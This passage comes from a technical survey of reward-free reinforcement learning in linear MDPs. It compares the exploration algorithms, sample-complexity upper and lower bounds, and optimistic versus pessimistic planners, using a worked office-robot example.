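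The inequality also gives a rough estimate of how many episodes are needed. After N episodes with the best mixture for step h, Λₕ is about N · V, so every policy in the set has an expected squared uncertainty of at most about d/N, and an expected uncertainty of at most about √(d/N). If every step has its own mixture and N episodes, the total prediction error is about Hβ√(d/N). This equals ε when N = H²β²d/ε², so the H mixtures together take H³β²d/ε² episodes. With β of order H√d, the total is d²H⁵/ε², and with β of order Hd it is d³H⁵/ε². But finding the best mixture requires knowing which features each policy leads to, which the robot does not know at the start.

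### Rewarding uncertainty

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid computing a design. They adapt the single-reward algorithm of Jin, Wang and colleagues so that the robot always heads for the features about which it is most uncertain. Each exploration episode works as follows:

1. For every step h, compute Λₕ from all earlier episodes and set uₕ(s, a) = min{β · ‖φ(s, a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, H}, with β of order dH.
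2. Use uₕ/H as the artificial reward. The division keeps it between 0 and 1.
3. Run LSVI backwards from the last step. The estimated value of an action is the regression's prediction plus uₕ/H plus uₕ, capped at H. The extra uₕ is an exploration bonus that keeps the estimate from being too low.
4. Run one episode with the action of highest estimated value in every state, and add the records to the dataset.

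In the planning phase, the algorithm replaces uₕ/H with the real reward and runs LSVI once on the whole dataset, again with the bonus, to compute the policy.

The number of episodes follows from the elliptical potential lemma. At each step, the squared uncertainties of the features the robot encounters over K episodes sum to at most about 2d log K. This extends the logarithmic sum in the analysis of RF-Express from state–action pairs to directions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties sum to about √(dK) per step, apart from logarithms, and to H√(dK) over all steps. Multiplying by β = dH shows that the estimated values sum to √(d³H⁴K) over all K episodes.

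These estimates are never too low, so they also limit how much artificial reward the best policy could have collected. More data can only reduce uncertainty, so the final artificial reward is no larger than any earlier one. After K episodes, therefore, no policy can collect more than about √(d³H⁴/K) of it. The planner's loss is at most about the expected sum of uₕ along its policy's path. This is H times the artificial reward, or √(d³H⁶/K), and it equals ε when

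K = Õ(d³H⁶/ε²).

Neither S nor A appears in the bound. For d = 10, H = 20 and four actions, it is smaller than the tabular S²AH³/ε² once there are more than about 1,400 states, ignoring constants and logarithms. The linear method would be a poor choice for the ordinary office with 30 rooms, where d = 120, because at ε = 1/2 its bound is 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, compared with 115 million for the best tabular methods.

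Part of this sample requirement comes from the analysis. Chen, Hu and colleagues use the uncertainty itself as the exploration reward, without dividing by H, and report that their parameter choice and analysis would also save a factor of H² here.

One of the three factors of d comes from the size of β. If V were a fixed function, β of order H√d would be enough to cover the regression error. But V depends on the data, so the proof uses a grid over value functions, as in the tabular case. Each function depends on the d regression weights and, because of the bonus, on the d² entries of Λₕ. As Qiao and Wang explain, the logarithm of the number of grid points for these bonus functions is of order d². The square root of this logarithm enters β, which grows from H√d to Hd. Since the number of episodes is proportional to β², it grows by a factor of d.

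### Random rewards and explorability

Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration*, use no bonus. Their algorithm, FRANCIS, approximates the optimal design with random rewards. It has one phase for each step p from 1 to H, and the phases go forwards, because the robot must be able to navigate the first p − 1 steps before it can explore step p. In phase p, it repeats this loop:

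1. Draw a random vector ξ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance σΛₚ⁻¹. It tends to be large in directions with little data.
2. Set the reward at step p to ⟨φ(s, a), ξ⟩ and the reward at all earlier steps to zero.
3. Run LSVI on the data from the earlier phases to find a policy for this reward.
4. Run the policy for one episode, record the transition at step p, and update Λₚ.

After about d²σ/ε² episodes, the algorithm doubles σ and continues. The phase ends when σ is of order H²d.

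Once ξ fixes a direction, ordinary planning is enough to find a policy. Searching directly for the policy whose expected features have the greatest uncertainty would mean optimizing over policies and directions together, which is computationally infeasible. The random reward doesn't always favor the most uncertain region, but with at least a constant probability the planned policy's expected reward is as large as the greatest uncertainty, so enough of the episodes make progress.

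Randomness costs a factor of d. The direct method would need a vector whose length, measured by Λₚ, is √σ, whereas a random ξ typically has length √(dσ). This makes the bound on the remaining uncertainty √d times larger, so the number of episodes is d times larger. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total is

Õ(d³H⁵/ε²).

Zanette and colleagues compare this with the d²H⁵/ε² samples that G-optimal design needs on a simulator that can start from any state and action. FRANCIS avoids the large β of Wang and colleagues because, without a bonus, its value functions depend on only d weights per step. However, its random rewards increase the number of samples it needs by the same factor.

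Because FRANCIS uses no bonus, it can also make a weaker assumption about the environment. The bonus in the algorithm of Wang and colleagues is not linear in the features, so their algorithm needs the expected next-state value to be linear in the features even when the value function is nonlinear. A linear MDP guarantees this for every function V. FRANCIS needs it only for value functions that arise from linear action values, a condition called low inherent Bellman error. Assuming only that the optimal action values are linear would be too weak, because Wang and colleagues prove that exploration without a reward can then take exponentially many episodes in H.

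In return, FRANCIS requires every direction to be reachable. Its explorability coefficient is

ν = min over directions x of max over policies π of |⟨E_π[φ], x⟩|,

where x has length 1, and the smallest value over all steps counts. If the robot can use single-lift buttons, ν is 0.71. With only the 60/40 and 40/60 buttons it is 0.14, and with only balanced buttons it is zero. The theorem requires ε to be at most about ν/√d when the total reward is at most 1. The reason lies in the random rewards. LSVI can propagate them reliably only if ξ has length at most 1, so σ has to start near 1/d. The algorithm can double σ only after the least explored direction has gained enough data, which never happens if no policy reaches it.

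In the office, every episode starts at the charging dock. No policy can reach another room at step 1, so ν is zero unless the features at that step leave out all other rooms. Even then, a room that the robot can enter at most 1% of the time limits ν to 0.01. With d = 120, ε may then be at most about 0.0009 of the highest possible total reward. A user who would accept a larger error must still collect enough episodes to meet this limit. At ε = 1/2, the formula alone gives 2 × 10¹³ episodes, but the limit raises the number to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

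Zanette and colleagues show that a dependence on ν is unavoidable in a more general setting, where a hard-to-reach state may carry a very large reward. This lower bound does not apply under the usual limits on the reward vector, and they leave removing the explorability condition to future work. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper calls the lower bound unconvincing and notes that tabular exploration does not need explorability, yet FRANCIS would fail in the tabular setting without it. The tabular algorithms avoid the problem by neglecting insignificant states. Wagenmaker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to directions, collecting less data in those that are hard to reach. This removes both the explorability condition and the extra factor of d, giving a leading term of d²H⁵/ε².

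## The minimal sample cost in linear MDPs

In a linear MDP with d features, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues needs about d³H⁶/ε² exploration episodes, and FRANCIS needs d³H⁵/ε². Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced d³ to d² and proved that no algorithm can improve on d², even one given the reward from the start. Earlier algorithms had reached d² only with a known reward and impractical running times. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2023) then brought the upper bound within a factor of H of the lower bound.

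### Less data in directions that are hard to reach

FRANCIS needs enough data in every direction, so it fails when some direction is out of reach. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead sort the feature vectors by how hard they are to reach, and accept more uncertainty about the harder ones. Their procedure, CoverTraj, handles each step h of the episode separately. It keeps a set X of unfinished feature vectors, which contains all of them at the start, and works in rounds. Round i has a tolerance γᵢ:

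1. Set Λ to the identity matrix. Define the artificial reward as min{1, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/γᵢ²} for features φ in X at step h, and as 0 everywhere else.
2. Run a low-regret algorithm on this reward for Kᵢ episodes, updating Λ and the reward after each one.
3. Move every φ in X with φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ≤ γᵢ² to a finished set Xᵢ.

Because the reward is capped at 1, it almost counts visits to uncertain features. Any feature in X whose uncertainty exceeds the tolerance gets a reward of exactly 1, however large that uncertainty is, so a policy's expected reward is at least its probability of reaching such a feature.

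After round i, no policy reaches the rest of X with probability above 2⁻ⁱ. Suppose some policy could. Rewards only fall over time, so this policy would have earned more than 2⁻ⁱ in every episode of the round, and a low-regret algorithm would have collected a total of at least about Kᵢ · 2⁻ⁱ/2. But by the elliptical potential lemma, the total reward cannot exceed about 2d log Kᵢ/γᵢ². This is a contradiction if Kᵢ is larger than about 2ⁱ · 4d log Kᵢ/γᵢ². Since Xᵢ comes from what the previous round left over, no policy reaches it with probability above 2⁻ⁱ⁺¹.

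The planner's loss from a set is proportional to the probability of reaching it times the uncertainty there. The tolerance can therefore double from one round to the next:

γᵢ ≈ 2ⁱ · ε/(√d · H²),

apart from constants and logarithms. The table shows the effect, with all entries relative to round 1.

| Round | Highest probability of reaching the set | Allowed uncertainty | Effective samples needed | Episodes per sample | Episodes |
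|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/64 | 8 | 1/8 |

Each sample from a harder set takes twice as many episodes, but the robot needs only a quarter as many samples. The episodes form a series that adds up to less than twice the first entry:

Σ 2ⁱ · d/γᵢ² = Σ d²H⁴/(2ⁱ · ε²) ≤ d²H⁴/ε².

Each step needs this many episodes, so all H steps take d²H⁵/ε² episodes. The loss stays within its limit because the factor β, which converts uncertainty into prediction error, is of order H√d here. One set at one step then contributes about H√d · 2⁻ⁱ · γᵢ = ε/H to the loss, and these contributions add up to ε over the episode.

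Suppose the only buttons that call just the freight lift are behind a door that opens once in 100 attempts. FRANCIS would have to reach the same accuracy there as everywhere else. CoverTraj finishes with this direction by round 7, when no policy can reach the remaining set with probability above 1/128. In round 7, it accepts 64 times as much uncertainty as in round 1, so it needs only 1/4,096 as many effective samples.

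### Where the lower-order term comes from

The contradiction argument needs an algorithm whose regret shrinks when little reward is available, as EULER's does in the tabular case. In round i, no policy can collect more than 2⁻ⁱ⁺¹ reward per episode, so the regret after K episodes is about √(C · 2⁻ⁱ · K) for some constant C. This falls below K · 2⁻ⁱ once K is of order C · 2ⁱ. With an ordinary regret bound of √(CK), K would need to be of order C · 4ⁱ, and Wagenmaker and colleagues give the resulting total as d⁴H⁸/ε².

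They use FORCE, an algorithm that the same five researchers published in 2021, for which C is about d⁴H³. The rounds continue until 2ⁱ reaches about √d · H²/ε. At that point the leftover set is so hard to reach that the planner can ignore it. Adding up C · 2ⁱ over the rounds gives d^(9/2)H⁵/ε episodes per step, so the full bound is

Õ(d²H⁵/ε² + d^(9/2)H⁶/ε).

The leading term exceeds the lower-order term only when ε is below 1/(d^(5/2)H), which is about 0.0003 for d = H = 10. With the same d and H, at ε = 0.1, the leading term is 10⁹ episodes and the lower-order term is 3 × 10¹¹.

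### Why separate steps save a factor of d

In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, β is of order Hd because the grid has to include all possible bonus functions. Each episode adds records at every step. The covariance matrix Λₕ₊₁, which determines the bonus in V̂ₕ₊₁, therefore depends on the same episodes as the records at step h.

CoverTraj uses different episodes for each step, so the matrix Λₕ₊₁ is unrelated to the errors at step h and the proof can treat it as fixed. The grid only has to cover the d regression weights, so the logarithm of its size is of order d, and β falls from Hd to H√d. This reduces the number of episodes by a factor of d.

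The robot has to collect H separate batches, and the planner uses only the records for one step from each batch. This multiplies the number of samples by H, while the method's savings divide it by d, so the method needs fewer samples overall only if d is larger than H.

The procedure can also handle some rewards that are not linear in the features. Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that this requires little modification if the planner can look up the reward for every state, action and step. But the extension cannot cover all nonlinear rewards at once. If the lifts can stop at any point in a continuous space, an adversary who has seen the data could reward exactly the recorded stopping points. The regression would then predict a reward on nearly every trip, even though the true probability of stopping at one of those points again is zero. This problem does not arise for a list of nonlinear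 rewards fixed in advance.

CoverTraj is also useful outside reward-agnostic exploration. Some learning methods need to be given a policy whose data cover all d directions. CoverTraj can collect such data without being given the policy, as long as one exists. If some policy's average of φφᵀ at step h has smallest eigenvalue λ, CoverTraj needs about dn/λ² episodes, plus a term that does not depend on n, to guarantee n effective samples in every direction. A robot that already knew the policy would need about n/λ episodes.

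### A lower bound that holds even for known rewards

The lower bound of Wagenmaker and colleagues starts from a linear bandit, a problem with a single decision whose chance of success is linear in the features of the chosen action. Suppose the robot stands in front of a control panel with d sliders. It can choose any setting φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) whose squares add up to 1, and a door then opens with probability

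1/2 + ⟨θ, φ⟩.

Each entry of θ is +μ or −μ, and the robot does not know the signs. The best setting moves each slider by 1/√d in the direction of the corresponding sign, which opens the door with probability 1/2 + μ√d. If the robot moves a fraction q of the sliders in the wrong direction, this probability falls by 2qμ√d. When μ√d = 4ε, such a setting is ε-optimal only if at most one sign in eight is wrong, so the robot has to learn most of the signs.

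One attempt reveals very little about them. Reversing the sign of entry i changes the success probability by 2μφᵢ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases is at most 20μ²φᵢ². Because the squares φᵢ² add up to 1, the divergences for all d signs add up to at most 20μ² per attempt, however the robot sets the sliders. Learning most of the d signs takes a total of order d, so the number of attempts is at least of order

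d/μ² = d²/(16ε²).

With d separate buttons instead of sliders, the robot would need about d/ε² presses, ignoring logarithmic factors, because it can measure each button to accuracy ε with 1/ε² presses. With sliders, the best action combines d small effects. Each effect has size μ = 4ε/√d, so detecting it takes d times as many attempts as detecting an effect of size ε.

To turn the panel into an MDP, let the open door lead to a room where the robot receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. If the door stays shut, the robot ends up in one of d other rooms, which give no reward. It cannot leave any of these rooms before the episode ends. The features of a setting are (φ/2, 1/2), so this is a linear MDP with d + 1 features. A loss of ε in total reward now corresponds to a loss of only ε/H in the probability of opening the door. Replacing ε with ε/H gives

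Ω(d²H²/ε²).

The robot knows from the start which room gives the reward, so it only has to learn how the sliders affect the door. If it uses fewer episodes than the bound, it fails with probability at least 1/10 for some choice of signs. The constant in the proof is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the bound shows how the required number of episodes grows, but not how many a particular building needs.

Hiding the reward cannot make the problem easier, so the same lower bound applies when the guarantee must hold for every reward. From this and the upper bound of d²H⁵/ε², Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that learning without a reward is no harder than learning with one in linear MDPs. Their claim is about the worst-case powers of d and ε, and they state that it holds only up to factors of H.

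Serving every reward increases β² by only a constant factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, β²/H² is the sum of two terms, each about d. The first comes from regression noise in d directions and is present even for a single fixed value function. The second comes from the grid over value functions, because d weights describe each function. In the tabular case, by contrast, the grid raises the corresponding quantity from a logarithm to S.

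### How this fits with the tabular factor of S

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA, and in tabular MDPs the every-reward guarantee requires S times as many episodes as the guarantee for a known reward. This seems to conflict with the result for linear MDPs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the linear lower bound for the office robot, where d is 120, is d²H²/ε² = 23 million episodes at ε = 1/2, even for a known reward. Tabular algorithms need only SAH³/ε² = 3.8 million for a known reward.

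Both results are correct, because the lower bound shows that some linear MDP with 120 features is this hard, and the office is not that MDP. In a tabular MDP, each state–action pair has its own coordinate, and the robot can only choose among these coordinates. No action combines 120 small effects, as a slider setting does. The panel has infinitely many actions, so no finite table can represent it.

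| Class of environments | Known reward | Every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | SA | S²A |
| Tabular, using only the linear bound with d = SA | S²A² | S²A² |
| All linear MDPs with d features | d² | d² |

The table omits H, ε, constants and logarithms. Up to these terms, a planner that treats the office as an arbitrary linear MDP needs more samples by a factor of A to serve every reward, and by a factor of SA when the reward is known. The gap between known and hidden rewards disappears in linear MDPs only because the hardest ones already require many samples when the reward is known.

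### A bolder exploration reward

LSVI-RFE, the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, records all H steps of every episode, as the algorithm of Wang and colleagues does. It therefore avoids the extra factor of H for separate batches, but must save a factor of d another way.

Hu and colleagues also change the exploration reward. Wang and colleagues use uₕ/H as the reward, where uₕ is the uncertainty multiplied by β, and add uₕ itself as a bonus, so almost all of the estimated value comes from the bonus. Hu and colleagues leave out the division by H, as Chen, Hu and colleagues did for linear mixture MDPs, and still cap the values at H. The estimated values over K episodes still sum to about √(d³H⁴K), because the new reward is only as large as the existing bonus. But the same sum now bounds a reward that is H times larger, which reduces the bound on the planner's loss from √(d³H⁶/K) to √(d³H⁴/K) and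 the number of episodes from d³H⁶/ε² to d³H⁴/ε².

### Weighting records by their noise

LSVI-RFE saves the factor of d by using weighted regression. Ordinary regression gives every record the same weight, even though the value of the next state varies much more after some actions than after others. LSVI-RFE divides each record's squared error by a number σ̂², and adds φφᵀ/σ̂² instead of φφᵀ to the covariance matrix.

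Ideally, σ̂² would be the variance of the next state's value under the real reward, which the robot does not know yet. LSVI-RFE uses the value function of the exploration phase instead. A quantity between 0 and H has a variance of at most H times its mean. The algorithm therefore multiplies an upper estimate of the next state's exploration value by H, caps the result at H², and calls it W. It then sets

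σ̂² = max{H, d²W/H}.

For the few records whose direction is almost new, σ̂² is at least Hd³. Otherwise, σ̂² is about d²H early on, when exploration values are close to H. As the robot learns, less uncertainty remains, so these values fall towards zero and σ̂² settles at H. With d = H = 10, σ̂² falls from 1,000 to 10, so an early record counts a hundredth as much as a late one.

LSVI-RFE also uses different bonuses in the two phases, multiplying the uncertainty by a factor of order d√H during exploration and √(dH) during planning. These factors look smaller than the earlier dH and H√d only because a typical record has weight 1/H, which makes the uncertainty √H times larger.

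The planning bonus can be smaller because the proof splits the planner's estimated value function V̂ into two parts:

V̂ = V⋆ + (V̂ − V⋆),

where V⋆ is the optimal value function for the real reward.

- V⋆ does not depend on the data, so the proof can bound its regression error without a grid. This gives a factor of √(dH).
- V̂ − V⋆ does depend on the data, and its grid has a logarithm of order d². But V̂ is at most V⋆ plus the estimated exploration value from any earlier episode. The difference is therefore small wherever exploration values are small, and its variance is at most about W. Dividing by σ̂² ≥ d²W/H leaves a variance of at most H/d². With d directions and a grid of logarithm d², the factor is √(d · d² · H/d²), which is again √(dH).

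The exploration reward is thus at least √d times the planning bonus at every state and action. If no policy can collect much exploration reward, it can collect even less planning bonus. The bound on the planner's loss falls from √(d³H⁴/K) to √(d²H⁴/K), so the number of episodes is

Õ(d²H⁴/ε²)

for sufficiently small ε.

The proof treats V⋆ as fixed, which is correct only if the reward is chosen without looking at the data. If an adversary chooses the reward after seeing the data, V⋆ depends on the data too. This is easy to repair. Optimal action values in a linear MDP are linear in the features, so d weights describe V⋆ at each step. The logarithm of the size of a grid over these weights is of order d, which changes √(dH) only by a constant factor.

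### An error in a related proof

LSVI-RFE builds on weighted regression from an earlier paper by the same three authors, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), which concerns regret for a known reward. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, found a technical error that invalidated the earlier paper's result. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022), in *VOQL*, trace the error to the monotonicity of the variance estimates. The algorithm weights each record using a variance estimate made when the record is collected, but the value function that the regression predicts keeps changing. The old estimate must remain valid for the new function, and the proof did not ensure this.

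Both papers avoid the problem. He and colleagues never let the estimated values increase, and update them only about log K times in K episodes. Agarwal and colleagues add deliberately over-optimistic and over-pessimistic value estimates. According to He and colleagues, the original authors have since repaired their proof with the rare updates. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the algorithm of He and colleagues, but clarifies when the updates take place and relaxes the rule for the weights. These small changes do not affect the leading term of the regret.

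The error matters here because LSVI-RFE also relies on old weights remaining valid. However, it needs a different inequality. The regret proof had to compare value functions from different episodes of the same learning process. LSVI-RFE has to compare the final planning values with the exploration values from each episode k:

V̂ ≤ V⋆ + V̂ₖ.

Hu and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step. The exploration reward and bonus sum to three times the exploration uncertainty term. One part covers the error in the exploration estimate, and the other two cover the planning bonus and the error in the planning estimate. The argument holds for every k because more data only reduces uncertainty and the exploration factor is at least as large as the planning factor. It does not require the exploration values to decrease from one episode to the next, so the error in the regret paper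 does not by itself undermine the bound for LSVI-RFE.

### From regret to a stronger lower bound

Hu and colleagues also raise the lower bound from d²H²/ε² to d²H³/ε². They use an environment from Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári's 2021 regret lower bound. The robot walks along a chain of rooms, and in each one it chooses a pattern of d − 1 plus and minus signs. It then moves to a rewarding final state with probability 1/H plus a small amount that depends on how well its pattern matches a hidden one. Otherwise, it continues to the next room. Each room has its own hidden pattern, so the robot has to learn roughly H patterns instead of one.

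In this environment, every algorithm has a regret of at least order dH√(HK) after K episodes. The step from regret to sample complexity works as follows:

1. Take any learner that returns an ε-optimal policy after K episodes.
2. Let it run, and then use its policy for another (c − 1)K episodes, where c is a constant.
3. The total regret over all cK episodes must be at least of order dH√(HcK).
4. The environment is built so that even the worst policy loses at most about dH√(H/(cK)) per episode. For large c, the first K episodes therefore account for only a small part of the total.
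5. The remaining episodes lose at most ε each, so Kε must be at least of order dH√(HK), apart from the constant c.

Solving for K gives K ≥ Ω(d²H³/ε²). This bound again holds for a known reward.

The environment has H + 2 states and 2^(d−1) actions. For d = H = 10, it has 12 × 512 = 6,144 state–action pairs, so a tabular algorithm would treat it as a far larger problem than one with about 10 features. Unlike the slider panel, this environment shows that having finitely many actions does not remove the factor d², although the number of actions has to grow quickly with d.

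The regret results also settle how many episodes are needed when the reward is known. He et al. prove a regret of Õ(d√(H³K)) for large K. Dividing by K, as in the tabular case, gives d²H³/ε² episodes for sufficiently small ε, which matches the lower bound. Comparing this with the bound for LSVI-RFE shows that exploring without the reward increases the number of episodes needed by at most a factor of H.

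### The remaining factor of H

The upper and lower bounds both contain d²/ε², so the powers of d and ε are settled. The bounds of Hu and colleagues still differ by a factor of H, which they attribute to how their proof handles V⋆. The proof allows the next state's value to have a variance of up to H² at every step, or H³ over an episode. But the variances along a policy's path add up to at most H², and tabular algorithms use this to save a factor of H.

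Using this fact would require weighting each record by the variance of V⋆, but V⋆ depends on a reward the robot has not seen. In linear mixture MDPs, Chen, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by searching a set of candidate functions for the largest variance, but this search is computationally inefficient.

Even knowing the reward would not directly fix LSVI-RFE, because the variances add up to H² along the path of a single policy, whereas the data come from exploration policies that pursue the artificial reward. Hu and colleagues suggest bounding the distance between these policies and the one the planner returns, and point to the analysis of RF-Express as a model.

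The tabular case gives some reason to expect that the upper bound can be lowered, because hiding the reward there adds a factor of S but does not change the power of H. Wagenmaker and colleagues also doubted that their H⁵ was optimal, and conjectured that better upper and lower bounds would meet. The upper bound has since fallen from H⁵ to H⁴, and the lower bound has risen from H² to H³.

### The bounds at moderate accuracy

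The table compares the bounds for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Leading term | Episodes | Lower-order terms and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | d³H⁶/ε² | 10¹¹ | None listed |
| FRANCIS (Zanette and colleagues) | d³H⁵/ε² | 10¹⁰ | Every direction must be reachable |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues, applied to linear MDPs | d³H⁴/ε² | 10⁹ | – |
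| CoverTraj (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | d²H⁵/ε² | 10⁹ | Adds 3 × 10¹¹ |
| LSVI-RFE (Hu and colleagues) | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁸ | Adds at least 10⁹ |
| Lower bound (Hu and colleagues) | d²H³/ε² | 10⁷ | Holds even for a known reward |

The leading terms fall from 10¹¹ to 10⁸, but at this accuracy the lower-order terms change the ranking. CoverTraj's full bound is about 3 × 10¹¹, which is larger than the bound of Wang and colleagues that it was meant to improve. In the proof for LSVI-RFE, the weights for almost-new directions add a term of order H³d⁹ to the sum of all σ̂². Carrying this term through the remaining steps gives at least d^(11/2)H^(5/2)/ε episodes, or 10⁹, which is ten times the leading term. The leading term is larger only when ε is below 0.01.

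Knowing the rewards does not avoid this problem in linear MDPs. After conversion to the usual reward scale, the regret bound of Agarwal and colleagues implies d²H³/ε² episodes plus a lower-order term of d⁶H⁶/ε. This term is 10¹³ in the example. Reward-aware algorithms for tabular MDPs have no such term. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that reinforcement learning has been fully characterized statistically only in relatively basic settings.

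The running times are polynomial but can be very long. LSVI-RFE takes on the order of d²AHK² operations for A actions, which comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ with four actions and K = 10⁸. CoverTraj's running time also grows with the number of actions, and if there are infinitely many, a factor exponential in d replaces A.

All these bounds are for the hardest linear MDP with d features. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, look for algorithms that need less data in easier ones. Their algorithm, PEDEL, uses the reward to rule out policies that are clearly worse than others, and explores the features that distinguish the remaining ones. They give an example where PEDEL needs less data than any low-regret algorithm. Without a reward, the learner cannot rule out policies this way, because any of them might be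 the best one for some later reward function.

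## From the dataset to a policy once the reward is known

Given a reward function, the planner computes a policy from the transitions recorded during exploration, without collecting more data. It runs dynamic programming with values estimated from these records, since the true transition probabilities are unknown. Planning methods differ mainly in whether they leave the estimated value of an action with few records unchanged, raise it or lower it.

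### Any solver on an estimated model

Jin and colleagues' planner estimates a model from transition counts and solves it as if it were exact. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this the plug-in approach and require the planner to use only the estimated model, not the recorded data. They also require that, for every reward, any policy within ε′ of the best value in that model be (ε + ε′)-optimal in the real environment. A user can then choose a solver that suits the problem, or share the model without the data.

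Chen, Hu and colleagues point out that the algorithm of Wang and colleagues for linear MDPs gives no guarantee with an arbitrary solver, since it never produces a transition model. In linear mixture MDPs a model does exist, but the regression may return weights such as 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 for three simulators, which would give a negative probability to a room that only the third simulator leads to. Chen, Hu and colleagues' algorithm therefore looks for weights that give valid probabilities and lie within the regression's margin of error. Such weights exist with high probability, because the true weights qualify. With finitely many states, finding them is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

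A solver picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. The plug-in approach is safe only if the data cover every policy the solver might pick because of such an error, including bad ones.

### Planning with a bonus

The planner of Wagenmaker and colleagues runs least-squares value iteration on the data from CoverTraj. Like the planner of Wang and colleagues, it raises its value estimates with an exploration bonus of β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}. With high probability the estimated value V̂ is at least the optimal value V⋆, so the loss of the returned policy π̂ is at most 2β times the uncertainty along π̂'s own path. Because π̂ is unknown until the reward is given, the data again have to cover all policies.

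Using a bonus in the planning phase simplifies the proof and does little harm once exploration has made uncertainty small in the states a policy is likely to visit. The bonus still seems out of place, because planning collects no new data that could correct the value of an overrated action.

UCBZero, the model-free algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, also plans with a bonus. It attaches the new rewards to the records and replays all K episodes in their original order, updating its action values as if it were learning for the first time. At the start of each replayed episode, it notes the policy that looks best under the current action values, and it outputs one of these K policies at random. Exploration used the same updates with zero reward and twice the bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the replayed values never exceeds the exploration value at the same point, so the errors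 shrink as the exploration values do. For the office robot, the method stores SAH = 2,400 action values instead of S²AH = 72,000 transition probabilities, although it also needs the records themselves.

### Planning with a penalty

Li and colleagues and Ridel and Cohen lower the estimates instead, an approach known as pessimism. Their planner values an action at

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = max{rₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − bₕ(s, a), 0}.

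Apart from constants and logarithms, the penalty bₕ(s, a) is √(v/n) + H/n, capped at H, where n is the number of records and v is the variance of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the next state. The planner can calculate v because the reward is now known.

With high probability, V̂ is now at most the true value of the returned policy. A bad policy can no longer win through lucky data, and the planner can lose only by undervaluing the optimal policy π⋆. Its loss is at most

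2 Σ dₕ(s, a; π⋆) · bₕ(s, a).

Only the penalties along the optimal policy matter, so a fixed dataset used for a single reward needs to cover only that policy. Exploration without a reward still has to cover every policy, but a gap in the data now affects only the reward functions whose optimal policy passes through it.

The penalty is valid only if the records behave like independent draws. Records from one episode do not, because the outcome at one step determines where the next record comes from. Ridel and Cohen split the episodes into two halves, use one half to calculate a safe lower limit on the number of visits in the other, and keep exactly that many records. Li and colleagues get such a limit from their predicted occupancies, so they do not need to split the data.

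### Four doors to the archive

Suppose four doors lead from a junction to the archive. A robot that gets through a door has ten steps left to spend in the archive and earns a reward of 1 for each. The north door opens 60% of the time and the other three open 30% of the time. Exploration stopped early, so the robot has tried the north door 1,000 times and each of the others only four times. The bonus and the penalty are both 10 × 1.5/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has tried the door. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a door's estimated value is too high by more than this amount is at most 1.1%.

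| Door | Times it opened | Plain estimate | With bonus | With penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 of 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| East | 3 of 4 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| South and west | 1 of 4 each | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

The plain planner chooses the east door and loses 3. At least one of the three poor doors looks this good or better in 23% of all datasets. The planner with the bonus also loses 3, and would do so whatever the few attempts had shown, because four records give a bonus of 7.5. The pessimistic planner chooses the north door and loses nothing.

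Pessimism would fail if the east door really opened 90% of the time, because the pessimistic planner would still choose the north door and lose 3. It would switch only after about 19 attempts at the east door, 90% of them successful. The planner with the bonus would stop preferring the poor doors once each had about 19 attempts. An exploration method that picks random actions at the junction would try each door about 250 times, and all three planners would then very likely choose correctly. The choice of planner therefore matters most when exploration has fallen short of its guarantee.

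### What the planner knows about the reward

So far, the planner could look up the reward rₕ(s, a) for any state, action and step. Sometimes it has only the rewards for the stored trajectories, as when someone scores the robot's logged behavior. Neural-network experiments often relabel stored data with a new reward similarly. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the rewards for the stored trajectories are enough when the reward function is linear, but not when it is nonlinear.

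The planner has to compare all actions in a state, including those the robot never took there. If pressing the freight-only button earns 0.8 and the passenger-only button 0.2, a linear reward must give 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for the button with features (0.7, 0.3), even if the robot never pressed it. Without linearity, that button's reward could be anything. In a tabular MDP, each state–action pair has its own feature, so the scores don't determine the reward of pairs missing from the dataset.

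When rewards are noisy, more tasks require more samples. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the log contains 100 samples of each. The worse button looks better with probability about 0.15%, so across 1,000 such tasks with independent noise, the planner will misjudge one or two. With 200 samples of each button, the probability falls to about 2 in 100,000. As with the union bound for a finite list, the number of samples has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of tasks N. Zhang and colleagues prove that this logarithm is unavoidable, with a lower bound of Ω(log(N) · H²SA/ε²).

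### Learning the reward from comparisons

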